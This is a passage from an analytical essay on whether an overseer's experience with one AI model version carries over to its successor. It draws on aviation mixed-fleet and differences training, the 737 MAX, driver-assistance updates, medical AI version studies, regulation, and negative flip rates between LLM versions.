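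To calculate a carry-over score for these pilots, we would also need to know how well untrained pilots would have done in the small aircraft, but we can make a rough guess. In a second experiment, pilots who studied the same curriculum from a book completed 98% of the tasks in another small aircraft. If untrained pilots would have completed 54% there, as they did in the jet, the score would be (77 − 54) ÷ (98 − 54), or about 0.5. The pilots would then have kept about half their advantage after moving to a very different machine, which looks like a bigger change than most software updates.

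Flying experience was a poor substitute for the training. The correlation between total flight hours and test scores was −0.36 among the trained pilots and 0.15 among the untrained, although neither figure means much with eight people. Casner considers working with automation a separate skill from flying. If working with AI is also a separate skill, an overseer's experience with models could help her with a successor in ways that knowing medicine would not.

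### Flying two types of airliner

Some airline pilots alternate between two types of aircraft, which is called mixed-fleet flying. Psychologists expect errors when two systems look alike but require slightly different actions, because a habit from one can have the wrong effect in the other. Switching to a keyboard with an important key in a different place can cause a mild form of this problem.

In *Mixed Fleet Flying Between Two Commercial Aircraft Types*, Lyall and Wickens looked for such negative transfer under the worst conditions they could reasonably expect. US-approved programmes typically let a pilot go three months without flying one of the two types. Their worst case was a pilot returning to one type after six months of flying only the other, with no refresher training. They also concentrated on unusual situations, such as engine failures and abandoned landings, where their analysis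 of the differences between the aircraft had predicted the most interference.

The researchers found a few cases of negative transfer, and more after the longer gap, but these were a small proportion of everything they tested. Many of them would have gone undetected under conventional statistical standards. They concluded that flying both types was "quite feasible".

They could name the causes of the problems they did find. The two aircraft had different procedures for an engine failure during take-off, which led to different procedures for abandoning a landing. Some operating limits also differed, including those for crosswinds. Lyall and Wickens believed that most of the trouble would disappear if the airline harmonised the procedures and limits. Bansal and colleagues' proposal for AI models is broadly similar, but a developer often can't list the differences between two models the way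 an airline can for two aircraft.

The result did not surprise the researchers, who point out that one manufacturer had built both types and given them much in common. The aircraft were probably the Boeing 767-400 and 777, which Lyall and New (2005) analysed for the same purpose in *Analysis Methods for Determining the Safety Consequences of Mixed-Fleet Flying*. Boeing designed the 767-400's displays to share the 777's layout, according to Aerospace Online's *767-400ER Flight Deck Upgrade* (2000). It could not offer an entirely new flight deck because airlines had insisted, before the aircraft was built, on flying it as part of their existing 757 and 767 fleets.

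Mixed-fleet pilots also train on both types before they fly either for the airline. So the study is good evidence that habits from one aircraft seldom interfere with what a pilot already knows about another, but weak evidence that a pilot could fly the second without training on it. US regulators assume that pilots could not. Gilson and Abbott explain in *Certification of Flight Crews for Advanced Flight Control Systems* that jet pilots need additional certification for each type or family of aircraft.

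Pilots' representatives are less comfortable with the practice than the researchers were. *Mixed Fleet Flying* (2015), a position paper from IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, opposes it because differences in layout, technology and procedures make it hard for pilots to stay highly competent. A low rate of negative transfer is less reassuring in a cockpit than in most workplaces, because pilots who reverted to old habits have crashed.

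### Driver assistance after a software update

Car manufacturers now send new driver-assistance software to vehicles over the air, so a system can work differently from one drive to the next, as the US National Academies point out. This resembles an AI update more than a change of aircraft does, because the driver keeps the same car and may not expect anything to be different.

Kim (2024), in *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, studied how well drivers understood advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) after an update. Drivers' understanding of the new system was associated with the features it shared with the old one, and inconsistencies between the two were associated with difficulty. That pattern follows from both this view and the previous one. Expertise helped where the systems matched but interfered where they differed, so how much of it carries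 over depends on what the developer changed.

Kim also found that drivers who tried a new system that warns of collisions and intervenes became more confident that they understood it, but did not understand it any better. Drivers who tried a new system that helps control the car did understand it better, though they weren't necessarily more confident.

A simulator experiment by Mason and colleagues, including Kim (2023), found much the same and may have supplied part of the dissertation's data. The Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Public Education on Automated Driver Assistance Systems* (2024) summarises it. The 96 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, and received an update that added either pedestrian detection or a traffic-jam feature. Experience with pedestrian detection was associated with higher confidence, and experience with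 the traffic-jam feature with better understanding. Drivers' confidence did not correlate with their understanding for either feature.

One possible reason is that drivers constantly see a traffic-jam feature working, whereas pedestrian detection does nothing visible until someone steps into the road. An overseer may feel that she understands a successor model after an uneventful week, which gives her just as little evidence.

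Research on drivers also casts doubt on the premise that overseers mainly learn principles. Casner's pilots had a textbook that explained the principles, but drivers commonly learn by trial and error. Carney, Gaspar and Horrey (2022) followed 39 people for about six months after they bought their first car with driver assistance. The owners' scores on a test of their mental models improved, largely because they learned more about the technology's limitations and much less because they learned how it works. They still scored below people who had received a short but thorough introduction. An overseer who learns only from use may likewise end up with a list of the model's failures, which is the knowledge an update is most likely to make outdated.

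### Whether a model's errors follow principles

Principles work well in a cockpit because engineers designed the automation to follow rules and wrote the rules down. A few of the jet tasks came close to oversight, such as saying what the aircraft would do when it reached 12,000 feet. A pilot can work out the answer from how the autopilot works, and it will be the same tomorrow. Nobody can work out this way whether a sepsis model will miss the next patient. No engineer wrote the rule that produces its errors, and retraining can shift them to different cases even when the developer changes only the random settings, as Srivastava and colleagues found with credit records.

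The skills differ as well. In the jet simulation, a wrong result usually meant that the pilot had given the automation the wrong instruction. An overseer of an AI model seldom has trouble operating it, but the model can produce a wrong answer even when she has done everything correctly. Knowing how to operate its successor won't help her notice such errors.

Even cockpit equipment can be too irregular to operate from general principles. The pilots in Casner's second experiment used another manufacturer's navigation computer, which sometimes required different procedures for the same task in different circumstances. They did worse on the first two flights than pilots had with the original computer, and caught up on the third after memorising workarounds for its oddities. The comparison is loose because different people used each computer. But a memorised workaround helps little on a computer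 with different oddities, and an overseer's knowledge of a model's quirks may be mostly of this kind.

### Knowledge of how AI systems fail in general

A defender of this view can accept all of that and still argue that the most valuable knowledge is more general. An overseer may have learned lessons that don't depend on the version, such as that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a correct answer, or that models do worse on cases unlike their training data. If successors inherit some of their predecessors' errors, part of her knowledge of the old model's quirks may remain useful too.

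Casner and Hutchins (2019) make an argument of this kind about cars, based on the history of aviation. As MnDOT summarises it, cockpit automation prevented many familiar crashes but caused new ones, and the crash rate fell to nearly zero only after airlines taught pilots about the automation, about themselves, and about how people and automation work as a team. Other things improved in aviation over those decades, so it is hard to know how much the teaching contributed. Casner and Hutchins recommend that drivers learn 26 things, some of which concern human weaknesses, such as the difficulty of staying vigilant, and so do not go out of date when the software changes.

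*Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023) provides the closest experimental support. It compared two kinds of training video. One listed situations in which the system might fail. The other instead stressed that the driver was responsible for watching the road and acting in time. In a driving simulator, drivers who had watched the video about responsibility took fewer long glances at a distracting task and took over sooner when a collision threatened. The video listing limitations brought no such benefit. Every car in the experiment also had a system that reminded inattentive drivers to look at the road, so the general lesson about responsibility helped even when drivers had those reminders.

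Long lists are hard to remember, and DeGuzman cites research in which drivers forgot limitations they had never experienced. But general warnings have failed too. In a test-track study by Victor and colleagues (2018), drivers were taught the system's limitations in a classroom and reminded to keep their eyes on the road, but 30% still failed to avoid an inflatable car in their path. Many of them had trusted the system to handle it.

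Casner favours explaining how a system works, but this method has also had mixed results. DeGuzman describes an experiment by Boelhouwer and colleagues (2019) in which drivers who learned how the sensors worked were no better at deciding when to take over, probably because they found the explanations hard to apply in fast-changing traffic. The pilot who recited the two questions had half a minute to think. An overseer who reviews a written report usually has that long, but one who watches an agent act in real time may not.

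General caution also doesn't help an overseer locate the errors. If the doctor in the hospital example knew only that a new version can fail in new places, she would have to check every patient, as the newcomer did, until she learned which ones the successor gets right.

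## The view that each version must be tested afresh

Checking every patient until errors appear takes a lot of work to learn what an update changed. A hospital could instead have the doctor try the successor on past cases with known outcomes before anyone relies on it. People who hold the most cautious of the three views think this test should always come first. They doubt that anyone can reliably predict how the next version will behave, whether the prediction is that the update will mislead an overseer or that her knowledge will carry over. They therefore give her no credit for her record with the old version until she and the successor have passed a test together.

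### The same score in two versions of an X-ray reader

CAD4TB, software made by Delft Imaging Systems, gives a chest X-ray a score for signs of tuberculosis (TB). A clinic chooses a threshold and sends everyone who scores above it for a laboratory test, so a higher threshold means fewer tests but more missed patients. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (Qin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) tested versions 6 and 7 on 12,890 X-rays from three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Everyone in the sample had also taken the laboratory test.

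With the threshold at 60, version 6 caught 92% of the people with TB and saved about 43% of the laboratory tests. Version 7, at the same threshold, caught 88% and saved 55%. A clinic that installed the update and left its settings alone would miss 120 of every 1,000 people with TB instead of 80. (The savings depend on how common TB is. These two percentages fit the study's own sample, a third of whom had TB. If 19% had it, the study's error rates would imply savings of roughly 49% and 64%.)

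Version 7 is nevertheless the better product. When both versions catch 90% of TB cases, version 7 correctly clears 73% of the people without TB and version 6 only 61%. But to get this benefit, the clinic has to lower its threshold from 62 to 50. Staff who read the scores themselves would also have to adjust. A 53 is more reason to suspect TB on version 7, where only about 27% of the people without TB scored above 50, than on version 6, where half of them scored 53 or more.

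The same study tested an update to a rival product, qXR, from the Indian company Qure.ai. At a threshold of 50, version 2 caught 93.0% of TB cases and version 3 caught 92.5%, while the share of tests saved rose from 51% to 58%. The threshold needed to catch 90% of cases moved only from 61 to 60, so a clinic could have kept its old settings with almost no loss in performance.

Both updates brought a new version number and better overall accuracy, but only one made the old threshold unsafe. A clinic could not have told which one without running each new version on known cases. Qin and colleagues advise evaluating new versions "as if they were new products altogether", using local data, and call for an independent centre that could do this quickly.

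Some of an experienced user's knowledge would still have applied. All four versions did worse on older people and on people who had had TB before, as did the human radiologists. But CAD4TB's weakness with patients referred by private doctors disappeared in version 7. A user who expected all of these weaknesses to persist would have been right about most of them, but could not have known which one had gone. Her experience is still useful for choosing what to test, as Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's ledger of old failures was.

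### A mammography tool through five tests

Comparing two versions can't show whether a model's behaviour becomes more stable as it matures. Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues (2025) followed one product, Celsus Mammography, through five tests in Moscow in *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*. The test set contained 100 mammograms, half with suspicious findings. Sensitivity is the share of mammograms with suspicious findings that the software flagged, and specificity is the share of the other mammograms that it cleared.

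| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 62% | 84% |
| 0.15 | 68% | 84% |
| 0.16 | 84% | 86% |
| 0.17 | 92% | 78% |
| 0.18 | 85% | 93% |

Accuracy stayed at 85% between versions 0.16 and 0.17, but the software missed fewer suspicious mammograms and raised more false alarms. A developer who announced only the accuracy figure would have reported no change. The next update shifted both error rates in the opposite direction. A radiologist who had learned from version 0.17 to discount the software's alarms and trust it when it raised none would then have had to adjust both habits.

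Some of this variation is probably chance, because each half of the test had only 50 mammograms. The drop in sensitivity from 92% to 85% amounts to three or four mammograms. Every version was also tested on the same mammograms, so the later versions' scores may be too high if the developer learned anything about the test set.

The Moscow team repeated the full accuracy test after changing the model's architecture, but after fixing a coding error they only kept monitoring the software in use, where it processed about 593,000 examinations at 112 medical facilities. As part of this monitoring, an expert radiologist scored a sample of the software's results each month.

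That review shows how hard it is to learn about an update from ordinary use. The scores dropped in months 15 and 16, and Vasilev and colleagues attribute the drop to a change of reviewer in month 15. But version 0.17, with its extra false alarms, arrived in the same month. The new reviewer may have been stricter, or the new software may have been worse in some respect, and the scores don't show which caused the drop. They could have shown this if the old reviewer had scored both versions on the same cases.

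### Testing the overseer and the system together

Both studies tested the software but not whether the people using it made better decisions after the update, which good software doesn't guarantee. In the hospital example, the successor would have passed any reasonable test of the system alone, yet twice as many errors reached patients.

A joint test would have revealed this problem. The hospital would give the doctor past cases with the successor's predictions, let her decide which to check, and count the errors she missed. But errors are rare. A random sample of 100 patients would contain about two of the successor's errors, far too few to judge her by. The hospital could add more cases that it knows the successor gets wrong. If it included 50 and she caught 40, her true rate of catching errors would probably lie between 67% and 89%, precise enough to show that she has stopped checking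 the elderly. But she might also notice that the model was failing unusually often and become more careful than she is at work. Keeping errors at their natural rate of 2% would avoid this, but the test would then need 2,500 cases to include 50 errors.

Because of this cost, institutions try to match the amount of testing to the change. They differ in whether they test the system, the people or both.

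### How aviation decides what pilots must relearn

US airline rules start from something close to the cautious view. *Differences training and related aircraft differences training*, a binding regulation in the US government's online eCFR, requires pilots who need training for a new variation of their aircraft to repeat each appropriate part of the initial course, unless the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that particular parts are unnecessary.

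The FAA's current guidance, *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), explains how the regulator reaches that finding. It sorts differences between aircraft into five levels, each with a minimum form of training.

| Level | Minimum training |
|---|---|
| A | Reading a bulletin or a revised manual page |
| B | A lecture, video or computer course |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces individual systems |
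| D | Practice on a device that reproduces whole manoeuvres in real time |
| E | Practice in a full flight simulator, sometimes with a separate qualification for the new aircraft |

The manufacturer lists the differences and proposes a level. If it proposes A or B, the FAA normally tests pilots who are experienced on the old aircraft and untrained on the new one. They first take a flight check in the old aircraft, to show how well they normally perform, and then a check in the new one that covers the differences. If they pass, level A or B is enough.

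If the pilots fail, or if the manufacturer expects to need more training, another test compares how the two aircraft handle. If pilots can't fly the required manoeuvres acceptably without training, the new aircraft is placed at level E. Pilots who succeed take the manufacturer's proposed course and a further check, then fly realistic routes with ordinary weather and air traffic control. The FAA includes these flights because a check samples a pilot's skills only in a "limited and highly structured environment".

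This process tests people and system together. It resembles the carry-over experiment described earlier, except that it has no newcomers. It can therefore show that experienced pilots are safe in the new aircraft, which is enough for the regulator's purpose, but not how much their experience helped.

The FAA can evaluate some changes by analysis, without a flight test. These include a higher maximum weight or a conversion from passengers to cargo, as long as the change doesn't affect handling and pilots need only level A or B training. The guidance also tells evaluators to carefully choose the older aircraft for comparison, so that they consider all the changes made over a design's lifetime. Otherwise a manufacturer could arrive at a very different aircraft through a series of small changes, none of which required much training.

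### What rules for AI systems test

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs fresh authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker that regularly retrains its AI software might therefore have to apply repeatedly. To avoid this, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, how the maker will test them, and their risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release those changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out its current, non-binding recommendations.

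The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), since replaced, gives an example about software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the maker can release the new version if it raises significantly fewer false alarms and its sensitivity stays within an agreed margin of the original's. If the new version can also predict instability, the maker needs new authorisation before advertising that ability, because the plan didn't cover it.

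This is mainly a test of the system. The maker has to say how it will inform users, and should retrain them where appropriate, but nurses don't have to show that they can work with the new version. A new version with the same sensitivity as the old one can also miss different patients. The FDA asks makers about performance in subgroups, so a careful maker might notice new errors among the elderly, but a nurse's mental model may group patients in ways that no subgroup analysis covers.

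The EU's AI Act has separate requirements for AI systems and the people who oversee them. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A "substantial modification", roughly a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose, requires a new assessment of the system. It doesn't automatically require a new test of the overseers, whose competence with the old version might seem to satisfy the Act. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so there is little experience of how organisations interpret the competence requirement.

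The EU published a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models in July 2025. Under the code, a developer can do less testing, including going without independent outside evaluators, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score no higher on simple tests of the relevant dangerous capabilities, and have no known differences expected to increase the risk.

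That is a sensible way to decide how much testing for catastrophic risks a model needs, but it would be a poor way to decide how much retraining its overseers need, because a model that is no better than its predecessor at designing a weapon can still make everyday mistakes in different places.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation's process looks like the best of these for anyone worried about overseers, but it failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft entered service in 2017 as an update of a model that thousands of pilots already flew. The FAA set the training for those pilots at level B, which they could meet with a short computer course and no simulator time.

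The course left out new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings set it off repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The House transport committee investigated the 737 Max crashes for 18 months. Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) quotes its finding that Boeing had concealed "the very existence of MCAS" from pilots. A passage quoted by Good Morning America says Boeing also played down the fact that MCAS was a new system, to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and a bigger training requirement. The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames the crashes on Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, and on "grossly insufficient oversight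 by the FAA". The committee's majority staff prepared the report without Republican staff.

One of those assumptions was that pilots' expertise would carry over from the older 737. Boeing expected them to recognise an MCAS malfunction as a runaway stabiliser, an emergency they had all trained for on that aircraft, and to respond in about four seconds, a figure reported by CBS News. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* adds that Boeing learned during development that pilots might not diagnose the problem quickly, but still relied on their existing expertise and changed neither the design nor the training.

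The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors. This time every pilot had to train in a full flight simulator, including those with years on the older 737. A panel of 737 pilots had tried out the proposed training two months earlier.

The FAA also changed who takes part in such evaluations. Before the grounding, the participating airline pilots typically came from US carriers and didn't necessarily represent a range of skill, according to Aviation Week's *New FAA Policy Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*. For large passenger aircraft, the current guidance calls for pilots of varying experience from both foreign and American airlines. The makeup of the test group matters for AI updates too, because almost any update will look safe if it is tested with unusually good overseers.

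The MAX had a dangerous design fault, and better-trained pilots might have lost control too, so the crashes don't prove that more training would have prevented them. After the first crash, pilots learned about MCAS from written notices, and the second crash happened anyway. The narrower lesson for testing is that the amount of retraining depended on a list of differences, and the company that drew up the list had a financial reason to keep it short. An AI developer is in a similar position when it describes its own update, and it also may not know what changed.

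### Renaming instead of testing

Most organisations that use language models have no regulator making them test a successor. In *When the Model Retires*, Hyungjin Lukas Kim (2026) studied what open-source software projects did when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model they relied on. Kim searched GitHub for recorded changes that moved a project off a retired model, and matched 5,139 of them to official announcements.

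In projects whose model had already shut down, about 93% of the changes replaced the old model's name with a new one in the existing code. Only 4.5% of all matched changes had a message mentioning an evaluation or regression tests, which check that what worked before still works. About 8% modified the prompts. An estimated 82% of the moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date, so in most cases nobody could still compare the two versions side by side.

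These figures probably overstate how often developers skip testing. A developer can test a new model without mentioning it, and 11% of the changes added some kind of check to the code. The 93% is what remained after Kim counted projects that had or added a layer for switching between models, so it includes some that also rewrote prompts or other code. Many projects on GitHub are hobbies, and when two people checked a sample of the matched changes, only 62% were genuine migrations, although Kim adjusted the main timing estimates for this. Even so, renaming was far more common than recorded testing.

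Some of the failures would also have been hard for an overseer to spot. In about 8% of genuine migrations, the application hid the error and kept running. One dog-breed identifier answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Experience of an earlier retirement didn't seem to help much. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of the changes came after the shutdown, both for the first retirement and for later ones, although the later fixes arrived sooner.

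Limited time is part of the problem. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, OpenAI promises six months for most models, and some preview versions get as little as two weeks. Kim estimates that 89% of the moves away from Anthropic's models came after shutdown, against 13% for an OpenAI service that gave a year's notice. Leaving that service required a larger rewrite, which may itself have encouraged planning. Still, an organisation can test people on a successor with the old version as a fallback only if the test is ready before the old version is shut down.

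### Whether there is time to test every release

The obvious objection to full retesting is that it can't keep up with new releases. According to trackers Kim cites, a language model now lasts 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. If a hospital needed three months to test a version that lasted six, it would spend half of that version's life using the previous one, and patients would miss the benefits of a better model during that time.

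In the hospital example, the old version lets through 10 errors per 1,000 patients. The successor lets through 20 if it misleads the doctor and 4 if she knows where to look. Testing therefore adds 6 errors for every 1,000 patients seen while the hospital keeps using the old version, and a misleading update adds 16 for every 1,000 seen before she notices. If she would take four times as long to notice the change as the hospital would take to test for it, testing reduces errors overall when more than about 9% of updates are misleading. If the test took as long as noticing, that threshold would rise to about 38%. A quick test can therefore be worth running before every release, but the hospital would need a particular reason to run a slow one.

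Defenders of retesting therefore reply that the amount of retesting can depend on the size of the change, as it does for aircraft. The weak point of this reply is how to measure that size. The Moscow team judged it by what the developer had altered, and treated code fixes as small. Srivastava and colleagues altered only the random settings of the training process and still got new errors. Anyone judging the two TB products by their version numbers would have expected similar changes from both.

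It would be safer to judge an update by how much the system's behaviour changes. An organisation can run both versions on a fixed set of past cases, which takes computer time but no time from the overseers. It can then compare how many cases each threshold catches, what kinds of errors each version makes, and which cases the successor gets wrong that its predecessor got right. Even when nobody knows the right answers, the cases on which the versions disagree show where behaviour has changed. On this evidence, qXR's update would have needed little more than a note to staff, while CAD4TB's would have needed a new threshold and some practice with the new scores. Compatibility training could make updates like qXR's more common, but someone would still have to run the comparison to check whether it had worked.

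A graded system also has to stop small changes from adding up. If each update is allowed to lower sensitivity by one percentage point from the previous version, ten updates could take it from 90% to 80% without any of them failing a test. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original as well as with the one before it. The same precaution would make sense for overseers, who may not have had proper training for several versions.

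Even a good comparison can miss rare errors. If an organisation runs 300 cases and finds no new errors, the successor could still be making a new error in one of every hundred cases. How many cases the organisation needs, and how often it must bring in the overseers, depends on how much errors usually change from one version to the next.

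## How far errors move between versions

An overseer who knows a model's errors will still know where to look if its successor keeps most of them, but will look in the wrong places if most of the successor's errors are new. Researchers can test this part of the dispute without overseers by running both versions on the same cases and counting the errors they share.

The usual measure is the negative flip rate, the share of cases that the old version gets right and the successor gets wrong. Some papers divide by all cases, which gives a lower rate, and others divide by only the cases the old version got right. The second rate equals one minus the compatibility score, because every case the old version got right either stays correct or flips. Rates here are of the second kind unless stated otherwise.

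### A list of old weak spots

Suppose an overseer has a complete list of the 200 cases, out of 1,000, that the old version gets wrong. The successor gets 150 wrong, so accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. The negative flip rate determines how many of those 150 errors are on her list.

If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the successor would fail on 15% of the cases the old version got right and on 15% of those it got wrong. That makes 120 new errors and 30 old ones. With a negative flip rate of 5%, only 40 errors are new.

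| | Unrelated errors | 5% negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| New errors, not on the list | 120 | 40 |
| Old errors that remain | 30 | 110 |
| Share of the successor's errors on the list | 20% | 73% |
| Chance of an error in a listed case | 15% | 55% |
| Chance of an error in an unlisted case | 15% | 5% |

In general, if a is the old version's accuracy, b the successor's and n the negative flip rate:

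coverage = 1 − (n × a) ÷ (1 − b)

Coverage, the share of the successor's errors that appear on the list of the earlier model's errors, has to be compared with the length of that list. The list here contains 20% of the cases, so a coverage of 20% is no better than chance. A poor model produces a long list, which covers most of its successor's errors even if the two models' errors are unrelated.

### Updates of small open models

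In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Jia Sheng and Yiwei Lu counted negative flips in five updates of freely downloadable models: Qwen 2 to 2.5, Qwen 2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3, and Gemma 1.1 to 2. The models were small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They answered six benchmarks, always choosing the most likely next word so that the answers could be reproduced.

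The last column of the table shows how well the old version's low confidence predicted the flips. It is the chance that a flipped answer had lower confidence than an answer that stayed right, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Benchmark | Negative flips per update | Negative flip rate | Prediction from low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | 217–365 | 25–29% | 0.74–0.84 |
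| GPQA (multiple choice, advanced science) | 38–61 | 29–47% | 0.65–0.75 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 31–132 | 3–24% | 0.54–0.68 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 115–248 | 5–55% | 0.55–0.70 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 10–17 | 10–25% | 0.44–0.64 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 17–40 | 10–14% | 0.48–0.70 |

These rates are mostly well above the 5% in the example, but they come from models that were often wrong to begin with. Some of the old versions' correct answers on multiple-choice questions must have been lucky guesses, which a successor would not reliably repeat.

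The update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 shows why a flip rate should be reported with accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, 365 of Qwen 3's roughly 1,692 errors were new, so a list of Qwen 2.5's errors would have covered the other 78%. That is more than the 73% in the example, but the list would have included 59% of all the questions. Qwen 3 got 76% of the listed questions wrong and 29% of the unlisted ones, so an overseer would have needed to check both groups.

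On GSM8K, where Qwen 2.5 already answered about nine in ten questions correctly, the list would have covered only about 62% of the successor's errors. It would still have been far more useful, because it would have held about 9% of the questions, and the successor got roughly 41% of those wrong but under 3% of the rest.

Low confidence predicted flips fairly well on multiple-choice questions and poorly on programs. So an overseer who can see the old version's confidence could add the correct answers it was unsure of to her list of weak spots, at least for multiple choice. Sheng and Lu describe the relationship as weaker on harder tasks, but difficulty can't be the whole reason. GPQA was very hard for these models, and confidence still predicted flips better there than on school mathematics.

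The form of the answer probably matters more. A multiple-choice answer is a single decision, and the model's confidence measures that decision. In a program, one wrong line can cause a failure but hardly affects a confidence score averaged over every word. Sheng and Lu hypothesize a similar explanation for the related finding that the successor's own confidence is most informative on multiple-choice questions.

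Confidence was also a worse guide to flips when the successor was much stronger. In a sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points on average. The prediction score on MMLU-Pro was 0.30, so the flips tended to be answers Llama 2 had been relatively sure about.

The researchers then tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old version. They chose those cases either by the successor's low confidence or by a signal based on how differently the two versions rated the same words. For Qwen 2 to 2.5 on school mathematics, choosing by confidence caught 40% of the negative flips and choosing by the signal caught 27%. The signal did better in two trials with programs, catching 31% against 15% for a Llama update and 29% against none for a Gemma update. Choosing cases at random would have caught about 10%.

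Only the Gemma trial clearly raised accuracy, by 1.8 points, or about three programs out of 164. In the other two trials, the gains from repairing flips were offset by losses on cases that the successor had got right and the old version got wrong. The researchers also picked the signals after seeing the results, so a team choosing in advance would probably do worse. Keeping the old version as a fallback seems a weak substitute for an overseer who knows where the new errors are.

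### Judging search results

Negative flip rates also vary widely among commercial models. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Chuting Yu, Guido Zuccon and Teerapong Leelanupab had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade texts from 0 to 3 on their relevance to a search. They kept the instructions fixed and changed only the model. A grade counted as correct if it exactly matched a human assessor's.

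The paper describes GPT-5 Mini's 28.0% loss, mentioned earlier, as a share of GPT-4o Mini's correct judgments, but its numbers fit only if the loss is a share of all judgments. For example, the loss was 6.7% going from Llama 3 to 3.1 and 21.8% going back, a difference of about 15 points. If both are shares of all judgments, that difference must equal the gain in accuracy. Accuracy rose by 13 points on one year's data and 17 on the other, an average of 15.

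GPT-5 Mini got wrong about 48% of the judgments that GPT-4o Mini had got right. A list of GPT-4o Mini's errors would have covered about 55% of GPT-5 Mini's errors, compared with 42% if the two models' errors had been unrelated, so the list would have helped an overseer only a little.

By contrast, only 2.3% of all judgments changed from correct to wrong between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, or about 5% of those 3.7 Flash had gotten right. The list of 3.7 Flash's errors would have covered about 95% of 3.8 Flash's. Google released the two versions within a few months of each other, and Yu and colleagues suggest that the model's grading was becoming more stable as Google refined it.

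The prompt also affected the result. GPT-5 Mini's loss was smaller with a longer prompt that made the model work through a set of questions about each text. But for the change from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, the loss was 4.8% with the shorter prompt and 11.5% with the longer one. An overseer can't tell from the two models' names alone how far the errors will move.

The researchers also asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to explain why newer Gemini versions had failed on cases their predecessors got right, and checked 50 of its explanations by hand. With the shorter prompt, 31% of the failures came from giving too much weight to one detail of the text. With the longer prompt, 18% came from a final grade that contradicted the model's sound reasoning. An overseer who reads the reasoning could catch such a contradiction even in a version she has never used.

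"Error" is a loose term in this study because people often disagree about whether a text deserves a 2 or a 3. Some of the flips are therefore changes in taste rather than accuracy.

### Coding agents

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studied whether AI judges can tell if a new coding agent is better than the last one. It also reports how successive versions of larger models did on the same 250 real software problems, using automated tests to check whether each fix worked.

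Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had different outcomes on 30 of the problems, and Opus 4.6 solved two more overall. It must have solved 16 that Opus 4.5 had failed, and failed 14 that Opus 4.5 had solved. Opus 4.6 failed 56 problems in total, so the other 42, or 75%, were problems that Opus 4.5 had also failed. That is close to the 73% in the example, where accuracy was also similar.

The table describes several updates in the same terms as the example. The coverage figures are approximate because they are calculated from each study's accuracy and flip counts.

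| Update | Task | Negative flip rate | Successor's errors on the old list | If errors were unrelated | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | 29% | 87% | 68% | Sheng and Lu |
| Qwen 2.5 → 3 | MMLU-Pro | 29% | 78% | 59% | Sheng and Lu |
| Qwen 2.5 → 3 | GSM8K | 3% | 62% | 9% | Sheng and Lu |
| GPT-4o Mini → GPT-5 Mini | Relevance, short prompt | 48% | 55% | 42% | Yu and colleagues |
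| Gemini 3.7 → 3.8 Flash | Relevance, short prompt | 5% | 95% | 52% | Yu and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | Software problems | 9% | 81% | 36% | Li |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3 Pro | Software problems | 7% | 87% | 45% | Li |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | Software problems | 7% | 75% | 23% | Li |

In every row, the old list does better than chance but misses some errors. For the coding agents, it misses between about an eighth and a quarter of them.

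### Flips that are only noise

Some of these flips would have appeared without any update. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same version can answer a question correctly today and wrongly tomorrow. If two versions each get a question right 60% of the time, a single run of each will show a negative flip 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4).

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) measured how far errors move between versions by asking each version the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. The updates were Llama 3 to 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 to 3, which Sheng and Lu also tested. A question counted as changed only if its number of correct answers differed between versions by more than the estimated noise.

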